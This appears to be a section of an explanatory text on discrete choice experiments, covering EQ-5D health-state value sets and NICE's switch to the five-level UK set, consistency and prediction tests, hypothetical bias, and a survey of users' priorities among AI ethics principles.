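*The Use of a Discrete Choice Experiment Including Both Duration and Dead* (Norman, Mulhern and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 30 studies have used duration in this way. In most of them, respondents never see a profile with zero years, so researchers infer the zero point from choices between longer lives.

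### Does each further year count the same?

The duration model assumes that the tenth year in a health state is worth as much as the first. The time trade-off makes the same assumption when it gives a state a value of 0.6 because respondents consider ten years in it equal to six years in full health. But people may care less about years further in the future.

Suppose a respondent considers a year in some state 0.6 times as good as a year in full health, but values each later year about 5% less than the one before. Her choices would then imply the following values:

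| Years in the state | Equally good years in full health | Implied value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 0.51 |

When a respondent compares a short healthy life with a longer life in a worse health state, she discounts the healthy years less because they come sooner. She can therefore value a few healthy years as much as a long life in the worse state, and the model estimates that state to be worse than she thinks it is.

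To test whether a health state's value changes with duration, researchers can estimate values separately from short and long durations, or add a weight on the square of TIME. If the value falls as the durations get longer, the state has no single value, and the result depends on which durations the researchers chose to show. Larger samples or more efficient designs would not correct this.

### The Australian experiment

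Norman and colleagues included both duration and death in an online survey to produce a value set for Australia. Each task offered two health states, lasting 1, 4, 7, 10 or 15 years, and "dead" as a third option. Respondents picked the best and the worst, which ranked all three. The researchers built 500 of these triplets, aiming for a low D-error, and each respondent got 12 at random.

Of the 7,359 people who opened the survey, the researchers turned away 2,245 because they already had enough people of their age and gender. 4,477 people completed at least one task, and 96% of them completed all 12. The median respondent spent 47 seconds on the first task but about 20 seconds on each task from the third on, and by the last task a quarter took 10 seconds or less. That is very little time to compare two lives described by five health problems and a duration, but the results of the simplest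 model barely changed when the researchers left out the fastest tenth of respondents, the slowest tenth or both.

They then fitted ten models to the data, from two ways of anchoring and five ways of handling several severe problems at once. The first way of anchoring ignores "dead" and uses only the preference between the two health states, which requires the assumption that the third option doesn't affect the odds between them. The second splits each ranking into three pairwise choices and treats "dead" as a profile with zero years. These are the values for 55555, the worst state:

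| How the model handles severe problems | Without the "dead" choices | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the losses from all dimensions | −0.896 | −0.442 |
| One extra loss if any dimension is at level 5 | −0.735 | −0.301 |
| One extra loss if any dimension is at level 4 or 5 | −0.511 | −0.226 |
| An interaction for each pair of dimensions at level 5 | −0.506 | −0.074 |
| An interaction for each pair at level 4 or 5 | −0.428 | −0.116 |

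Including the "dead" choices raises the value of the worst state in every model, by between 0.28 and 0.46. A cure that takes someone from the worst state to full health is worth 1.9 QALYs a year in the first model without these choices, but less than 1.1 in the fourth with them. A year of life in full health is worth exactly 1 in all ten. Using the "dead" choices therefore shifts money from treatments that improve life to treatments that extend it.

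### Why asking about death changes the values

One of two possible explanations Norman and colleagues offer is that people don't value every year equally, so a line fitted to lives of 1 to 15 years becomes inaccurate when researchers extend it to zero. In the discounting example, the error is in the right direction, because states look worse than they are when the model relies on comparisons between longer lives. All ten models are linear in time, so they can't show how much of the gap this explains.

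The other explanation is that people don't treat "dead" as a life of zero years, because the word may have a special significance for them. Someone who would never choose death, perhaps for religious reasons, ranks it last in all 12 tasks, and the model can only fit her answers by raising the values of the health states. It raises them even if her choices between the other options suggest that she would rather have one year in a terrible state than ten years in it.

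Norman and colleagues recommend including the "dead" choices because a value set should predict whether people consider a state worse than dead. This seems reasonable, since death is one end of the scale and it is odd to locate it without asking people about death. But the argument is weaker if the answers mainly reflect a refusal to choose death. Norman and colleagues also acknowledge that such questions may be too difficult or unethical to ask in some populations.

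### Several problems at once

The five ways of handling severe problems matter because a severe problem lowers the value of someone's health more when it is their first than when they already have another. In the recommended set, extreme pain subtracts 0.285, extreme anxiety subtracts 0.238, and having one or more dimensions at level 5 subtracts a single further 0.153. Adding extreme anxiety to full health therefore lowers the value by 0.391, from 1 to 0.609, while adding it to extreme pain lowers the value by 0.238, from 0.562 to 0.324.

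The models with an interaction for every pair of dimensions are more flexible, but they put some states in the wrong order. In the last model in the table, which includes the "dead" choices, the published weights imply a value of about −0.12 for 55555 and −0.16 for 55355, in which usual activities are only a moderate problem. The value rises when usual activities worsen from level 3 to level 5 because the change adds four positive interactions that together outweigh the loss. The third model has a different fault, in that it gives hardly any state a value between 0.5 and 0.8, because the value falls so much as soon as any dimension reaches level 4.

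Norman and colleagues therefore recommend the second model, even though three of the other four fit the choices better by the usual measure. That is a sensible decision, but it requires the researchers' judgment because the respondents' choices can't settle it. The published confidence intervals for the losses are narrow, for example 0.269 to 0.301 for extreme pain, but they cover only sampling error within the chosen model and leave out the much larger differences between models.

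Oddly, in the recommended set, slight problems with usual activities do not lower a health state's value, and severe and extreme anxiety lower it equally, apart from the extra 0.153. Graduates were over-represented in the sample because the researchers set quotas only for age and gender. About 44% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 28% of Australians.

### The English value set that NICE declined

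The United Kingdom's value set for the original EQ-5D, which has three levels per dimension and 243 states, came from interviews in 1993. When the five-level questionnaire spread, health economists needed a new value set, and the hybrid model of Devlin and colleagues was meant to supply one for England.

The new values were much higher than the old ones. The worst state had a value of −0.285, up from −0.594 in the three-level set, and only 5.1% of states were valued as worse than dead, compared with over a third before. When values are closer together at the top of the scale, a treatment can improve them less, so the change mattered a great deal to companies and patients.

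NICE declined to use the value set. It explained in 2019 that an independent quality assurance team and four outside experts had raised concerns about the data, which came from interviews with around 1,000 people, and about the methods used to model them. The criticism covered the whole study, so it doesn't count specifically against the choice tasks. *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, a request for advice from NICE and the Department of Health and Social Care, notes that the researchers behind the value set rejected the criticism and published a defence of their methods.

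For the time being, NICE told companies that they could collect data with either version of the questionnaire but had to convert all answers to the three-level values from the 1990s. Even when patients described their health using five levels, the values came from people who had considered only three.

### The new UK value set

NICE also recommended a new valuation study with stricter supervision. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report the results in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The team conducted 1,200 interviews, 92% of them by video call, and used the composite time trade-off to value 102 health states. They excluded answers that participants later said they would reconsider. They then estimated values for all 3,125 states with a Tobit model, a type of regression for answers that can't go beyond a limit, in this case −1.

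The published value set uses only the time trade-off answers, so it has no choice weights to anchor. It still assumes that each year counts the same. Norman and colleagues think time trade-off and choice experiments probably give different values, and note that no outside standard shows which is closer to what the public wants. The Australian and UK sets are therefore not directly comparable, and a difference between them is weak evidence that Australians and Britons have different views about health.

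A steering group oversaw the UK study, with members from NICE, the health service, the government and EuroQol, the foundation behind the questionnaire. A separate team checked the data at several points and tried to reproduce the modelling. These safeguards make errors less likely, but they can't show which method measures the right thing.

Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, compare the old and new sets:

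| | Three-level set | New five-level set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 243 | 3,125 |
| Value of the worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Average value of all states | 0.137 | 0.322 |

The worst states have nearly the same value as before, but most states in between now have higher values. Part of the reason is how researchers modelled the old data. The three-level set subtracts an extra 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem, a deduction that applies to 87% of its states. The averages give every possible state the same weight, however rare it is among patients.

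NICE argues that the new set better reflects what people care about today. That is plausible, since the earlier interviews are more than 30 years old, and Rowen and colleagues find that anxiety and usual activities now count for relatively more. But the questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model also changed, so the higher values alone don't show that the public has become less worried about poor health.

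### What the switch does to medicines

To see the practical effect, Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 NICE decisions from 2016 to 2024. They converted the old values to new ones with data from 50,000 people who had completed both versions of the questionnaire, and left everything else in the economic models unchanged. These are the median changes that NICE reports from their analysis:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY |
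|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, doesn't extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Two hypothetical medicines show why the effects go in opposite directions. The first extends life by a year in a health state valued at 0.6 in the old set and 0.68 in the new one, so its benefit rises by 13%. The second leaves life expectancy unchanged but improves health from a state valued at 0.5 in the old set to one valued at 0.7. If the new values are 0.65 and 0.775, the gain shrinks from 0.2 to 0.125, because the new set rates the illness as less severe and so leaves less to gain from treating it.

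The medicines in the third group treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. A medicine in this group that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old set would cost nearly £40,000 per QALY after the median increase, well above the new threshold. A cancer medicine's cost per QALY would fall from £38,000 to about £33,000, so it could be approved.

These figures are uncertain, particularly for the third group, where NICE points out that 11 decisions can't represent all medicines that improve quality of life. The direction of the changes is more certain, because the extra QALYs fell in all 11 cases and rose in all 17 cancer cases. For medicines that extend life in other conditions, the cost per QALY fell in seven cases and rose in four.

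NICE doesn't expect the switch to have much effect on which medicines patients can get. It says many medicines in the third group add very few QALYs, so even a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Whether this is true depends on how much a medicine saves on other care. Suppose a medicine costs £1,000 and saves £800. Its net cost is £200, so a price cut of £74 offsets a 37% loss of QALYs. If it saves nothing, the price has to drop by £370. NICE bases its view partly on confidential commercial data, so outsiders can't check it.

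NICE acknowledges that some groups may lose out, including people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis. It plans to brief its committees about these groups and remind committee members of the flexibility they already have. NICE also gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions by multiplying their QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7. A separate analysis found that the new values would rarely change this weighting.

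After a consultation in April and May, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set for medicine appraisals and guidelines (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). Lamb writes for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which checked 71 appraisals, found the same pattern, and warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association represents companies that would have to cut their prices, but its results agree with those that NICE commissioned. Under the plan NICE consulted on, the new values apply only to evaluations that start after it updates its manuals, and it won't reopen old decisions just because the values have changed.

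### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world's population loses to each disease and injury, uses a reversed scale. A disability weight of 0 means no loss of health, and 1 means a loss as great as death. If a condition has a weight of 0.25, four people who live with it for a year together lose as much health as one person who dies a year early.

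The weights come from paired comparisons. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and say which person is healthier. As in Thurstone's work on handwriting, the share of respondents who pick one description indicates how far apart the two conditions are. Each description covers a whole condition, so the researchers estimate one position per condition and don't split the condition into attributes.

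These comparisons don't measure how bad a condition is relative to death either, so researchers have to add questions about whether it does more good to save some number of lives or to prevent a larger number of cases of a condition. If people consider preventing 1,000 deaths as good as preventing 4,000 cases of a lifelong illness, the illness has a weight of 0.25 on a scale where death is 1. Researchers can use the answers for several conditions to convert the results for all conditions to this scale.

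Asking people who is healthier differs from asking which of two lives they would choose. Someone might judge a deaf person less healthy than a person with mild depression but prefer to be deaf. A disability weight therefore measures what people think about health, which can differ from the value they would place on living with the condition.

### How much risk patients accept

Benefit–risk studies are closer to the original choice experiment. Patients choose between treatments that differ in effectiveness and risk, and researchers calculate the greatest risk patients would accept for a given benefit. The method is the same as for willingness to pay, with risk instead of money.

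Suppose that halving the number of migraine attacks has a weight of +0.9, and each percentage point of risk of a serious infection has a weight of −0.6. On average, patients would then accept up to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 percentage points of additional infection risk to halve their attacks. This result is a ratio of two weights from the same survey, so it doesn't depend on setting the value of death at 0. These studies are therefore easier to anchor than a value set, but the result applies only to this benefit and this risk.

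The calculation also assumes that each additional percentage point of risk lowers utility by the same amount. If patients mainly distinguish between "some risk" and "none", the first point might lower utility by 0.6 and each further point by only 0.2. They would then accept 2.5 points of risk for the same benefit. Researchers can't learn much about risks far above the highest level they showed patients.

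The average can also hide groups of patients who tolerate very different levels of risk. A regulator who wants to know whether anyone would reasonably take the medicine therefore needs the distribution of accepted risks, for instance from a latent class model.

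## Tests against repeated answers and real choices

A respondent who picks the more accurate AI assistant today might not pick it again tomorrow, and she might never pay for it. Researchers therefore repeat questions to see whether people answer the same way, and compare their answers with their real choices.

### Asking the same question twice

The simplest test repeats an early task at the end of the survey. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, did this with eight published political science experiments, on subjects such as immigrants, housing developments and climate agreements. They collected new answers from 3,289 Americans, who each took two of the eight surveys. Each survey had five tasks and then repeated the first one with the left and right columns swapped.

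On average, people gave the same answer to a repeated question 77% of the time, ranging from 73.0% to 80.7% across the surveys. Random answers would match 50% of the time. The researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check, so inattention probably doesn't explain much of the inconsistency. None of the project's 9,472 participants reported noticing a repeated question.

Someone who always ticks the left-hand box would look consistent if the repeated question were identical to the first. Swapping the columns exposes this habit, because she then chooses a different option the second time. Repeated questions cannot reveal a mistake that people make both times, such as misunderstanding an attribute level.

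In a separate survey, Clayton and colleagues repeated the questions after about a week. 79.5% of the choices matched, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% of answers to ordinary questions about party and policy. If people's tastes had changed much in a week, fewer choices should have matched than in surveys that repeated the question within minutes. The surveys differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from how people answer rather than from changing tastes.

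Averages are much more stable than individual answers. The eight original studies reported 170 average marginal component effects (AMCEs), and the median correlation between a study's published effects and the new ones was 0.9. But a high correlation only means that the pattern of effects is similar, and all the effects could still be too small.

### How random answers shrink the estimates

In an earlier example, 69 out of 100 people chose the assistant that asks before it acts, which gave a weight of 0.8. If a fifth of the respondents answer at random, the expected share drops to about 65%, and the estimated weight to 0.63. The other weights shrink in a similar way, so random answers have much the same effect as a lower scale.

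Clayton and colleagues propose a correction for AMCEs. They assume that each respondent really prefers one of the two profiles in a task but reports the other with probability τ, which is below one half. Two answers to the same task then match if both are right or both are wrong:

share of matching answers = (1 − τ)² + τ²

If 77% match, τ is 0.13, so about one answer in eight is an error. Now suppose that adding an attribute would change someone's preference in favour of a profile. Her chance of choosing that profile rises from τ to 1 − τ, when without errors it would have risen from 0 to 1. Averaged over everyone, this gives

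measured AMCE = (1 − 2τ) × true AMCE

To correct the estimate, the researcher divides it by 1 − 2τ, here 0.73. An AMCE of +0.16 for asking first becomes +0.22.

Within one sample, the correction divides every AMCE by the same number, so it doesn't change their order or their ratios. It matters more when researchers compare groups. Suppose the true AMCE of asking is +0.20 among both older and younger people, but older people make errors in 5% of their answers and younger people in 20%. The measured AMCEs are then +0.18 and +0.12, so younger people seem to care less.

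This concern is realistic because Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, male and non-white respondents. They advise researchers to estimate τ separately for each group. When they did so for more than 4,400 differences between groups in the eight studies, the correction enlarged about 82% of them, shrank 12% and reversed the sign of 5%. In Hainmueller and Hopkins's survey about immigrants, men and women had seemed to differ by 4 percentage points in how they judged people who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the difference was about half a point and no longer statistically significant.

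Researchers who didn't repeat a task can still estimate τ from their existing data. Some pairs of tasks happen to share several attribute levels, and people's answers to two tasks agree more often when fewer attributes differ. Clayton and colleagues extended this trend to zero differences and got close to the directly measured consistency in all eight studies.

The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to what people prefer and that the errors in the two answers are independent. Respondents who overlook the same row both times make the estimate of τ too low.

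It is less clear whether people always have a definite preference to report. In the logit model, somebody who finds two assistants almost equally good will often change her answer when asked again. She would repeat it 51% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.3, and 79% of the time if they differ by 2. Consistency should therefore depend on which profiles are compared. Clayton and colleagues tested this by showing 48 pairs of news articles to two samples. Pairs with consistent answers in one sample were only slightly more likely to have them in the other (correlation 0.23, not statistically significant). That favours their assumption that consistency doesn't depend on the profiles, but they had only about 50 respondents per pair in one sample and 100 in the other, so they could easily have missed differences of a few percentage points.

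A corrected AMCE also describes what people would choose if they never made errors, which may not be the best forecast of their real choices. Clayton and colleagues think people answer these questions inconsistently because the questions are as complicated as real decisions. If so, voters probably make similar errors when they vote, and the uncorrected AMCE could be closer to what happens in an election.

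### Tasks with an obviously better option

Another common check is the dominance test, a task in which one option is better in every respect. For example, one assistant might get 5% of its answers wrong, ask first and cost £10, while the other gets 10% wrong, never asks and costs £20. Anyone who picks the second fails the test.

*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 112 health experiments published in 2015. About half included an internal check of this kind, and 46% of those with a dominance test excluded people who failed it.

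But attentive respondents can also fail a dominance test. With the weights from the theory section, the two assistants differ in utility by 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, and the logit model predicts that 9% of respondents will choose the worse one. If the assistants differed only by £10 in price, it would predict 38%. Respondents who answer at random, meanwhile, pass half the time. If 10% of a sample fails, it could be that 20% answered at random, and excluding those who failed would leave half of the random responders in the data. Or all respondents may make occasional mistakes.

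*Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* (2006) argues that such deletions may be inappropriate for several reasons. It considers two groups that researchers have removed: people who don't prefer more of a good thing to less, and people who seem to decide on a single attribute.

Members of the first group may have reasons that the survey doesn't record. A respondent who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical assistants may suspect that the cheaper one sells her data. Members of the second group may simply have strong preferences. Suppose a respondent has a weight of −0.7 per percentage point of wrong answers and average weights on everything else. The smallest accuracy gap in the survey, 2% versus 5% wrong answers, is worth 2.1 to her, while asking first and a £20 discount are together worth only 1.8. Apart from random slips, she always picks the more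 accurate assistant, even though a £50 discount would change her mind. If the researcher deletes the answers of people like her, the estimated average weight on accuracy will be too low.

Keeping every respondent also distorts the results, because random answers shrink the estimated weights. *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics* notes that there is no standard for how many failed tests should disqualify a respondent's data. Its respondents completed 12 ordinary tasks and two test tasks, and those who failed a test answered questions about their choices. The researchers then used a latent class model to look for patterns of choice that contained useful information. This approach seems better than a fixed exclusion rule, although a class with weights near zero can include both careless respondents and those indifferent to the attributes.

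Debriefing questions ask respondents about the answers they gave. Pearce et al., in *How are debriefing questions used in health discrete choice experiments?*, surveyed researchers and found that on average they analysed only 37% of these questions. The researchers used the results less than half the time, usually to exclude respondents or to interpret the overall findings.

### Order effects and ignored attributes

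The order of the rows may affect how much attention people give each one. To test this, researchers randomly assign respondents to different orders and compare the weights. Suppose asking first has a weight of 0.8 in both orders, but the price weight is −0.05 when price is in the bottom row and −0.07 when it is in the top row. Willingness to pay for asking first is then £16 with price at the bottom and about £11 with price at the top. Randomising the order in the main survey averages over such effects but doesn't remove them, because no row position is neutral.

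Tiredness and practice can also change the answers as the survey goes on. In the Australian health survey, people answered much faster after the first few tasks, which could mean that they had learned the format or had stopped reading carefully. Repeated tasks help to distinguish these explanations. In Clayton and colleagues' main study, each respondent completed two sets of six tasks, and the results for the two sets were not materially different, so people didn't become much less consistent, at least over 12 tasks. In three further surveys, the researchers compared repeats with and without the columns swapped, and the difference was too small to matter for their correction.

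Attribute non-attendance means that a respondent ignores an attribute, perhaps to make the tasks easier. If 30% of people never look at the price and the rest give it a weight of −0.05, the average price weight is roughly 0.7 × −0.05 = −0.035. Dividing the 0.8 weight for asking first by the size of that average gives a willingness to pay of about £23, compared with £16 among those who do look at the price. The £23 figure would be misleading if everyone considers the price when they have to pay it.

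Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, or fit a latent class model in which some classes have a weight of zero on an attribute such as price. Neither method clearly separates ignoring the price from not caring about it. Eye-tracking, which records where people look, can show that someone never looked at the price row, but not whether the price affected the choice of someone who did look.

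Think-aloud interviews can reveal more about why people choose as they do. In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) mention an unpublished study on prostate cancer treatments that researchers stopped after such interviews showed that doctors and partners influenced patients' choices too much to be left out. In a later experiment on childhood vaccination, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues included such influences and found that they mattered far more to mothers than the attributes of the vaccine. Respondents can therefore pass consistency tests even when a survey omits the main influences on their real choices.

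### Do people do what the survey predicts?

Quaife and colleagues searched the health literature up to August 2015 for experiments that compared predictions with actual choices. They found only eight, six of which had enough data on individuals for a meta-analysis. These covered decisions such as whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B or treat a latent tuberculosis infection.

The meta-analysis treats the predictions like a medical test. Sensitivity is the share of people who took up the offer for whom the model had predicted this. Specificity is the share of people who declined for whom the model had predicted a refusal. The pooled sensitivity was 88% (with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 92%) and the pooled specificity 34% (23% to 46%). Adding up the counts that Quaife and colleagues list for each study gives this table:

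| | Took up the offer | Declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted uptake | 565 | 135 |
| Model predicted refusal | 73 | 71 |

The predictions were right in 636 of 844 cases, or 75%. Always guessing "yes" without running a survey would have been right 76% of the time, because 638 people took up the offer.

Of the 206 people who declined, the models identified only 71. When a model predicted that someone would decline, it was right about half the time. A clinic that used these predictions to decide whom to call with a reminder would miss about two thirds of the people who needed one.

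The table only weakly supports the conclusion of Quaife and colleagues that predictions of uptake are reliable. Of the people predicted to accept, 81% did so, compared with 76% of everyone. The models did somewhat better on total uptake, predicting 83% against the actual 76%, because some of the errors cancelled out. That might be accurate enough for planning how many doses of a vaccine to order.

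Selection may also bias the results. In some studies, the researchers knew what their respondents had later done for only about a quarter of them. If people who accepted the offer were easier to follow up, the models would look better than they are, because the models are best at predicting acceptance.

### More recent evidence

Zhang and colleagues extended the search to July 2024 and found 14 studies, 10 of which they could pool in a meta-analysis. Sensitivity was almost unchanged at 89%, but specificity rose to 52% (confidence interval 32% to 72%). The studies varied widely.

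Much of the improvement comes from one team in Rotterdam, whose leader, Esther de Bekker-Grob, also co-wrote the review. Without that team's three studies, sensitivity is 85% and specificity 39%.

Some of the rest comes from counting one study differently. In a French experiment, patients with sleep apnoea could choose between a breathing mask and an oral appliance. Quaife and colleagues counted only three patients as having declined the mask, while Zhang and colleagues counted 81. According to the newer figures, 57 of the 138 patients used the mask and 77 used the appliance, so nearly everyone counted as declining the mask must have chosen the appliance instead. Predicting which of two treatments a patient will choose is useful, but it is not the same as predicting who will refuse treatment.

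The individual studies show how misleading the overall share of correct predictions can be. This table uses the counts in Zhang and colleagues' review:

| Decision | People | Declined | Refusals predicted | Correct overall | Correct if one always guesses "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia test (2009) | 111 | 4 | 2 | 81% | 96% |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for newborns (2015) | 247 | 39 | 6 | 80% | 84% |
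| Bowel cancer screening (2019) | 406 | 33 | 25 | 97% | 92% |
| Flu vaccine (2020) | 377 | 133 | 101 | 87% | 65% |
| Bowel cancer screening (2022) | 568 | 48 | 3 | 90% | 92% |

In the first study, by Ryan and Watson, visitors to a British family planning clinic filled in the survey and then saw a doctor, who offered them a chlamydia test. Almost everybody accepted, including 19 people the model had predicted would decline. Zhang and colleagues point out that the survey may have helped people prepare for the decision, which should have made their answers match their behaviour more closely.

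*Can healthcare choice be predicted using stated preference data?*, a study of flu vaccination, reports the most encouraging result. Dutch participants each completed 16 choice tasks with an opt-out, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with data from general practices. The model identified 101 of the 133 people who didn't get vaccinated. The researchers also interviewed people whose survey choices didn't match what they did.

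The two screening studies come from the same team, but the 2019 model correctly predicted 25 of 33 refusals and the 2022 model only 3 of 48. One possible reason is that the 2019 model allowed people to differ at random in how much they liked the opt-out, while the 2022 model did not. If most people accept screening, a model that gives similar people the same general willingness to be screened will predict that almost all of them accept. Two studies are too few to tell whether this explains the difference.

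Many health experiments can't predict refusals this way because they don't let respondents refuse, as in nearly all the Iranian studies mentioned earlier.

### Ranking, trade-offs and uptake

A researcher might conclude from the survey on AI assistants that, across the levels shown, accuracy matters more than asking first, that asking first is worth £16 a month, and that 43% of people would choose assistant A. The studies in the table test only the third kind of claim.

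Everyone who decided whether to get a flu vaccine was offered much the same one, so their decisions provide little evidence of how much protection they would give up to avoid side effects. A model that captures who generally likes vaccines can predict such decisions well, even if its weights for the attributes are wrong.

This kind of information seems to have been important. ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a statement from a professional society for health economics, summarises the team's study on flu vaccination and screening. Respondents' general attitude to the intervention and their experience with it were among the characteristics that consistently helped to explain differences between them. In the statement, De Bekker-Grob says that the experiments predict real choices if the model allows for differences in both scale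 and preferences. But someone who had a flu vaccine last year will probably have another, and a researcher could guess that without any choice tasks.

To test a ranking or a trade-off, researchers need real options that differ in their attributes, such as hospitals. In a Dutch study that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model predicted that 58.5% of breast cancer patients would choose a hospital known for its high quality of care, but 21.7% did. For cataract surgery, the predicted share was 53.6% and the actual share was 34.4%. Most of the breast cancer patients went to hospitals described as nearby.

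People may care less about quality, relative to distance, than they say in surveys. But survey respondents could see how good each hospital was, and many patients may not have known this when they chose. In that case, the weights could be right for informed patients and still give a poor forecast.

An accurate forecast of how many people will choose an option doesn't confirm the weights, because many different sets of weights could produce a similar forecast. In rural Tanzania, a model predicted that 56.7% of women would give birth at home, and 60.8% did.

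Estimated trade-offs have the least support. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the 14 studies examined trade-off ratios, but none compared these ratios or willingness to pay with real behaviour. Many researchers run choice experiments to estimate these ratios, so this is a serious gap, at least in health.

### Hypothetical bias

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people choose in a survey and what they choose in reality. Quaife and colleagues list several possible causes. People may intend to give up smoking next month and then have a cigarette when the time comes. They may also answer strategically, for example by understating what they would pay for a public service in the hope of keeping it cheap.

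Quaife and colleagues cite earlier reviews of willingness to pay, mostly in transport, in which the median bias ranged from 25% to 300%. If people overstate by these amounts, someone who says they would pay £16 would actually pay between £4 and £12.80. Some of the studies in those reviews asked people directly how much they would pay, so the range may not apply to choice experiments.

The effect of bias on the results depends on which weights are biased. If respondents say yes to assistants too readily but compare them with one another honestly, the weight of "neither" is too low. The survey then overstates uptake, but the estimated willingness to pay £16 for asking first is still correct. If respondents take the price too lightly because they won't be charged, the price weight is too small. A price weight half its true size would double the estimated willingness to pay for every feature.

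Researchers can measure the bias by making one choice binding. For instance, they could give each respondent £20, have her complete ten tasks, and then draw one task at random. She receives the assistant she chose in that task and pays its price out of the £20, or keeps all the money if she chose "neither". Since any task might count, it is in her interest to answer each one honestly. A second group, assigned at random, answers the same tasks without consequences, and any systematic difference between the two groups' weights is due to the stakes.

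Binding choices require products that exist, or at least ones that the researcher can provide, so a choice between ten years in pain and seven in full health cannot be binding. People may also spend money they have just received more freely than their own.

A cheaper remedy is a script, often called "cheap talk", that respondents read before they start. It might warn them that people tend to say they would pay more than they really do, and ask them to imagine that the money will leave their account today. Another remedy is to convince respondents that their answers will affect a real decision. According to Quaife and colleagues, such remedies have had mixed results. A script also can't match its warning to the size of the bias, and it may make honest respondents too cautious. Without real choices to compare with, the researcher can't tell whether it corrected too little or too much.

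### Combining surveys with market data

When some real choices are available, researchers can estimate one model from both the survey responses and the market data. The survey is better at separating the effects of attributes that always occur together in the market, and the market data show how many people actually buy.

The model assumes that the trade-offs are the same in both settings but the scale may differ:

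V(market) = market constants + β × attributes

V(survey) = survey constants + μ × β × attributes

Here β stands for the weights, and μ is the scale of the survey relative to the market. The constants represent the general appeal of each option, including "neither". As in the hybrid model for health states, the researcher maximises the sum of the two log likelihoods. Hensher and colleagues explain that two data sources are enough to identify the ratio of their scales.

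Suppose the survey gives weights of −0.2 per percentage point of errors, 0.8 for asking first and −0.05 per pound. No assistant on the market asks first, but sales data give weights of −0.1 for errors and −0.025 for price. Both are half the survey weights, so μ is 2, and the market weight for asking first should be 0.4.

Now suppose that 50% of respondents would choose the existing assistant over "neither", but only 20% of people subscribe to it. The company wants to know what would happen if this assistant asked first at the same price:

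| Basis of the forecast | Share now | Share if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 50% | 69% |
| Actual share, scale from the survey | 20% | 36% |
| Actual share and scale from the market | 20% | 27% |

The forecasts differ greatly, although asking is worth £16 a month in all three.

Researchers can use the kind of test that Swait and Louviere proposed for comparing groups to check whether survey answers and market choices share the same trade-offs. If the estimated price weight were the same in both sources but errors counted for half as much in the market, the trade-offs would differ, and forcing the weights to be equal would hide that. The test isn't possible when the survey asks about a product that nobody has yet had the chance to buy.

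Market data have their own biases. For example, if expensive assistants are better in ways the researcher hasn't recorded, buyers will seem less sensitive to price than they are. In health, there may be no suitable market data at all. Louviere and Lancsar (2009), in *Choice experiments in health*, attribute the field's reliance on surveys partly to the lack of normally functioning markets.

People also have to know that a product exists before they can buy it, whereas everyone who takes a survey is told about it. Hensher and colleagues describe buying as a sequence in which consumers become aware of a type of product, get interested, check whether they can afford it and decide whether to buy now or later. If only 40% of people know about the assistant in the example, its 20% share means that half of those who know about it subscribe, as the survey predicted. Asking first would then raise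 the share to 24% instead of 27%, and the company might gain more from advertising.

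## Surveys of how people want AI systems to behave

Governments, companies and charities have published hundreds of documents on AI ethics, which mostly name the same principles, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They rarely say which principle should come first when a developer can't satisfy them all. Several research teams have used choice experiments to find out what users would put first.

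### Eleven principles in four countries

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. The survey used 11 principles from an earlier review of 84 ethics documents. Each respondent imagined one of three situations: an AI system helping with medical treatment, assessing a bank loan application or teaching students. The respondent then chose between two AI systems 11 times, with four randomly drawn principles shown for each system.

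Every principle came with an icon and two or three short promises. Privacy, for example, meant that the system respects users' privacy, treats privacy rights as a core design principle and keeps data secure. Solidarity meant that it supports social cohesion, respects workers' rights and treats the social safety net as a core principle. A logit model gave these weights, with solidarity set to zero:

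| Principle | Weight |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 |
| Transparency | 0.155 |
| Trust | 0.150 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 0.144 |
| Responsibility | 0.124 |
| Dignity | 0.077 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 0.076 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.049 |
| Sustainability | 0.016 |
| Solidarity | 0 |

The weights are small, though all except sustainability's differ significantly from zero. If two systems share three principles and the fourth is privacy in one and solidarity in the other, the model predicts that 56% of people will choose the one with privacy. If the alternative to privacy is fairness, the figure is 51%. A system with the top four principles would get only 64% of the choices against one with the bottom four. On average, the model assigns a probability of about 51% to the system a respondent chose, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

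Because both systems always had four principles, the choices only show how much more people value one principle than another. The weights could be the same whether every principle were worth a great deal to everyone or nothing at all, so the zero for solidarity doesn't mean that people don't care about it.

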